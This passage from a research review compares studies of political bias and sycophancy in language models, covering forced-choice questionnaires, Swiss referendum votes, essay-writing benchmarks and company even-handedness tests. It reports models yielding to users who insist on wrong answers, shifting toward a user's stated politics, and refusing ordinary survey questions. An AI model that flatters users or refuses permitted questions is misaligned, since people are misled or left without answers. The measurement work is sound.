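Some of the older models' agreement was only a tendency to answer "yes". The 16-point increase in Qwen 2.5 72B disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no". The newer models' resistance mostly remained, but its apparent growth across releases depends on how the neutral question is worded. If that question is "Should I go with Luna?", even older models agree less when the user adds "right?", and release order no longer predicts the effect.

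A model that resists "right?" can still follow the user's opinion. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had already settled on an option.

A test of more direct pressure gives better evidence of improvement. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes four-turn conversations in which a user insists, for example, that 5 × 9 = 54, or begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave way 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for models released since mid-2025. Most of these conversations have a correct or responsible answer, which a contested political question lacks.

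Some newer models adapt more to a user's politics than older ones do. In the test by Törnberg and Schimmel, the conservative label moved GPT-4o's compass score from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2, and GPT-5's from −1.07 to 0.47, more than twice as far. GPT-5 mini and nano also adapted more than GPT-4o in *Political Plasticity*. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both from autumn 2026, responded less to a user's stated ideology than the open models did, but this doesn't show a trend because the test didn't include their predecessors. Newer models seem better at standing firm when a user is plainly wrong or pushes for agreement, but there is no good evidence that they defer less to a user's politics.

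## Whether forced choices predict what models do elsewhere

People usually ask an assistant for more than a one-word answer, such as an essay, an explanation or advice on how to vote. A lean found with forced choices matters more if it also appears in those replies.

### From a questionnaire to real referenda

Barmettler gave models two sets of questions about Swiss politics. The first was the Smartvote questionnaire, which 66 models answered in German with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". The second was 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received text from the official voters' booklet and had to vote yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the German questions, which left eight models. Both sets used forced choices, so the main difference was that the second set used actual bills instead of general proposals.

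On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' positions, from left to right, with the model's agreement with each party. The correlation averaged −0.77 across the eight models. On the referenda, where Barmettler compared the models with the parties' voting recommendations, the average was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the centre. The average model was 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referenda. All eight correlations moved in the same direction between the two tests, which would happen by chance with a probability of 2 ÷ 2⁸, or 0.008.

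A model's left-right position on the questionnaire also didn't predict its lean on the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weaker evidence than the shift of the whole group, because with only eight models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.55 would fit the data. The 66 models that took the questionnaire also varied less than the members of a single party did in four of the six parties, and such small differences can hardly predict differences on another test.

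The change from four options to two makes the sizes of these shifts unreliable. Smartvote answers count as 100, 75, 25 or 0, and agreement is 100 × (1 − squared difference ÷ 100²). A model that answers "rather yes" therefore agrees 94 per cent with a politician who says yes and 44 per cent with one who says no. On a referendum, a yes would give 100 and 0. Barmettler argues that the change in options could lower agreement but couldn't move its peak from the left to the centre, while accepting that the scale may still have some effect.

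Barmettler's preferred explanation for the shift is that models endorse progressive principles but reject specific bills once they see the trade-offs. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The main referendum prompts contained only a summary paragraph, without the arguments for and against, and adding the full text left 81 to 96 per cent of the votes unchanged.

### Agreement with the voters

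The table compares the models' German votes with the results. A vote counts as close if the winning side got at most 55 per cent (13 votes) and as decisive if it got more than 60 per cent (27 votes).

| Model | Voted yes | Matched voters, all | Close | Decisive | Same answer in four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 94% |
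| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85% | 69% | 96% | 83% |
| Command A | 50% | 79% | 54% | 89% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 73% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 71% | 54% | 85% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 70% | 38% | 88% | 81% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60% | 54% | 74% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the voters on 12 of the 13 close votes. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 600 attempts, and a summary of a bill contains few clues to a result of 51 to 49. The two models probably remembered the results, especially as the prompt gave the title and date of each vote. Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for this comparison. Agreement didn't fall significantly on votes held after a model's release, but Command A and Llama, for example, each had only eight such votes.

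Memory of the referendum results could also explain some of the centrism. Barmettler doesn't think so, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But centre parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referenda, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. The best evidence against this explanation is DeepSeek's answers, which matched the voters on only 70 per cent of the votes but matched Die Mitte on 88 per cent.

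The language of the question had a statistically clear effect only for Llama and Mistral. Llama voted yes on 94 per cent of the proposals in Italian, compared with 54 to 65 per cent in the other languages. Differences between a model's French and German answers didn't follow those between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons. The consistency figures also depend on how often a model votes yes. Even if Grok's votes in the four languages were unrelated, they would all agree on about 61 per cent of the proposals, because Grok nearly always voted no. For GPT-5.4, the figure would be about 13 per cent.

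### Two models that voted no on almost everything

In German, Grok rejected 94 per cent of the 48 proposals and Mistral 83 per cent. Twenty-three of the proposals had a progressive aim and 17 a conservative one. Grok rejected 21 of the progressive proposals and 16 of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 18 and 15. Neither model's rejection rates differed significantly between the two groups, so these votes don't show a left-right lean.

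A left-right score would hide this behaviour. Mistral's answers were progressive on 20 of the 40 classified proposals (five yeses and 15 noes) and conservative on the other 20. Its score would be 0, the same as that of a model whose answers depended on the content of each proposal and happened to split evenly.

Barmettler attributes the noes to resistance to change, but a habit of saying "no", like the one Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas, would produce the same votes. Barmettler asked no reversed questions, so the best evidence for telling these explanations apart is how the votes changed with the language. Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German, 19 per cent in French, 38 per cent in Italian and an even higher share in Romansh, however one counts its many refusals there. A general resistance to change should have appeared in all four languages. Grok's yes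 share stayed between 6 and 17 per cent, which fits either explanation.

The published percentages are consistent only if voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, including all eight that Mistral supported in German and all three that Grok supported. The chance that voters had accepted all of eight randomly chosen proposals is less than one in a thousand. Mistral's answers therefore did depend on the proposal, or on a memory of the result, even though it rarely said yes. A model that rejected everything would have matched the voters on 54 per cent of the votes, only six points below Grok.

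### What models write when asked for an essay

In *IssueBench* (2026), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues tested models on the kind of writing that users request. From 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, they extracted 212 political issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana", and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They worded each issue in three ways, neutrally, as a good idea and as a bad idea. This gave about 2.49 million possible prompts, and they used 636,000 of them to test ten models. One of the ten, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified every response, including its own, as wholly or mostly for the issue, neutral, or mostly or wholly against it. It sometimes confused "wholly" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

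With neutral prompts, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and arguing for or against on 111. Some of those stances are uncontroversial, because 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies.

Users could usually override a model's default stance. GPT-4o mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt called the issue a good idea, and consistently critical texts on 197 when the prompt called it a bad idea. But the more often models praised an issue by default, the less often they wrote a wholly critical text about it on request (correlation −0.58).

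For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models' responses to the neutral prompts with the answers of American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers state their positions. They scored each issue from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, and their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On some issues the models were further to one side than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5.

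The left lean found with forced choices therefore also appears in essays, at least in these models, most of which date from 2024. However, the study didn't ask the models the same questions in yes-or-no form, so it can't show whether a forced answer on one issue predicts the essay on that issue. Röttger's team had earlier used the same statements in both formats and found that the answers often conflicted.

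The essay topics also resemble questionnaire items more than referenda. GPT-4o mini wrote most favourably about subjects such as "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability". Many people share these aims, and a model could praise them in an essay and still advise a voter to reject a particular housing or climate bill.

### Essays in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, adapted the method to two languages. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined each issue with 100 templates, three framings and two languages, giving each model 36,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against, calculated from the published results.

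| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On the Chinese issues, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese. The models that rated world leaders in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shifted in a similar direction, so here a restricted answer format and free writing gave similar results. On the American issues, the two American models also became more favourable in Chinese, while the two Chinese models became less favourable.

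Lim and Röttger conclude that language had a slightly larger effect than the model's country of origin. Some of the language effect may come from the translation. One of the issues on which several models changed most was "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". In English the phrase suggests covert interference, but in Chinese it reads more like a drive to extend the country's influence abroad. A favourable text also doesn't necessarily favour the country concerned, because the American set includes closer ties between China and Russia "in opposition to the U.S."

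### The request can contain the lean

The phrase that replaces X in a template such as "write a blog about X" can suggest an answer. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* tested this in August 2026 by comparing 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples, covering three policy issues and three wars. Human raters, who could award ties, ranked the templated prompts most realistic 25 per cent of the time, the model-written ones 36 per cent and real ones 39 per cent.

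GPT-5.4 mini then answered both sets of prompts, and three other models scored the replies from −2 to +2. On neutral requests for information about climate change, the average score was −1.63 (strongly towards urgent action) with templates and −0.39 with model-written prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral user, the replies averaged 0.48 points from the centre with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of this difference. On these topics, the templates used phrases such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which suggests a judgement.

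This shows that open-ended tests are at least as sensitive to wording as yes-or-no questions. The researchers wrote their own phrases, so it doesn't prove that the IssueBench results are too high. It also doesn't show that the smaller figure is correct, because a model that writes "neutral" prompts may word them in ways that invite a balanced reply.

The same experiment included requests for information and opinions, which are closer to advice than essays are. With neutral model-written prompts, GPT-5.4 mini stayed within 0.4 points of the centre on every topic. Its replies leaned when users took sides, moving 0.8 to 0.9 points towards users who favoured more immigration but staying near the centre for those who wanted less.

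### How companies test their own models

AI companies have mostly chosen open-ended tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use and miss bias in what a reply emphasises or omits. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

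- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side only;
- refusing without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones. The score has no political direction, so it can't be compared with a left-right score from a battery.

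OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 per cent of those political replies could show signs of bias and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to defend Republican healthcare policy and one to defend the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The conditions differed, because Claude received its usual general instructions, which include advice on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini received none.

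GPT-5 also graded a sample, and its verdicts on even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92 per cent of the time. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic now tests its models for even-handedness before each launch. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored only about half as high on a similar test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, so a high even-handedness score, like a measured political position, applies only to the test that produced it.

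Paired requests and forced choices also measure different things, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the left-wing answer whenever it has to choose. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid volunteering opinions on contested subjects, so a forced choice would measure behaviour that the company tries to prevent.

### What people on both sides accept

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies to questions on 20 divisive issues, whereas neither company's main scores come from human readers. The researchers adapted 200 questions from Reddit and generated eight replies to each. Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one reply and rated how much they approved of it. The researchers then converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

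Their definition of a neutral reply has two conditions. First, no other reply may win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Second, among the replies that meet the first condition, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first condition, a reply that everyone disliked equally would count as neutral.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
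|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The reply with a paragraph for each side met the definition best on 12 of the 20 issues. Its approval was 8 points higher among conservatives and 3 points lower among liberals than that of GPT-5.4's default reply. The two sides rated Grok's default replies almost as evenly, but on 19 of the issues another reply got higher approval from one side without getting lower approval from the other.

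Participants liked balanced replies less on some subjects. Approval among opponents of legal abortion fell by 26 per cent when the reply included the other side as well as their own. One participant who read a balanced reply on school vouchers objected that the issue did not have two sides. These averages are more reliable than the results for any single reply, because each reply had only about 19 raters.

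Four of the five default replies were more popular with liberals, which fits the left lean found in most forced-choice studies. Harrison (2025) describes an earlier Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean in models' answers. The exception also fits, since a version of Grok 4.1 was the outlier on the economic axis in tests by Sakhawat and colleagues. But on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the default replies were more popular with conservatives.

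### When a forced-choice result is useful

Forced choices are most informative about situations where a model must also choose, such as when software requires it to approve or reject a post, or a voter insists on a one-word answer. They are also an easy way to detect changes between two versions of a model or find subjects that deserve a longer test. The questions should still resemble the real task, because the models' answers to general proposals poorly predicted their votes on Swiss bills.

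Forced choices are a poor basis for predicting what advice a model will give on a particular law, how balanced its essays will be, or whether people on both sides will find it fair. They also shouldn't be used to judge which of two models with similar scores will lean further in conversation.

A team that wants to use its battery for such predictions can test the link on a sample. It could take 60 contested items, calculate their bias scores from both wordings, and then request 20 short texts on each subject. The percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against gives a second score for each item. Correlating the two scores across items within one model is more informative than comparing a handful of models, but random error will lower the result:

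expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If the reliabilities are 0.9 for the forced choices and 0.6 for the texts, even a perfect underlying link would produce a measured correlation of only 0.73. The team should measure both reliabilities, by splitting each set in half and comparing the halves, before concluding that the model's writing differs from its forced choices.
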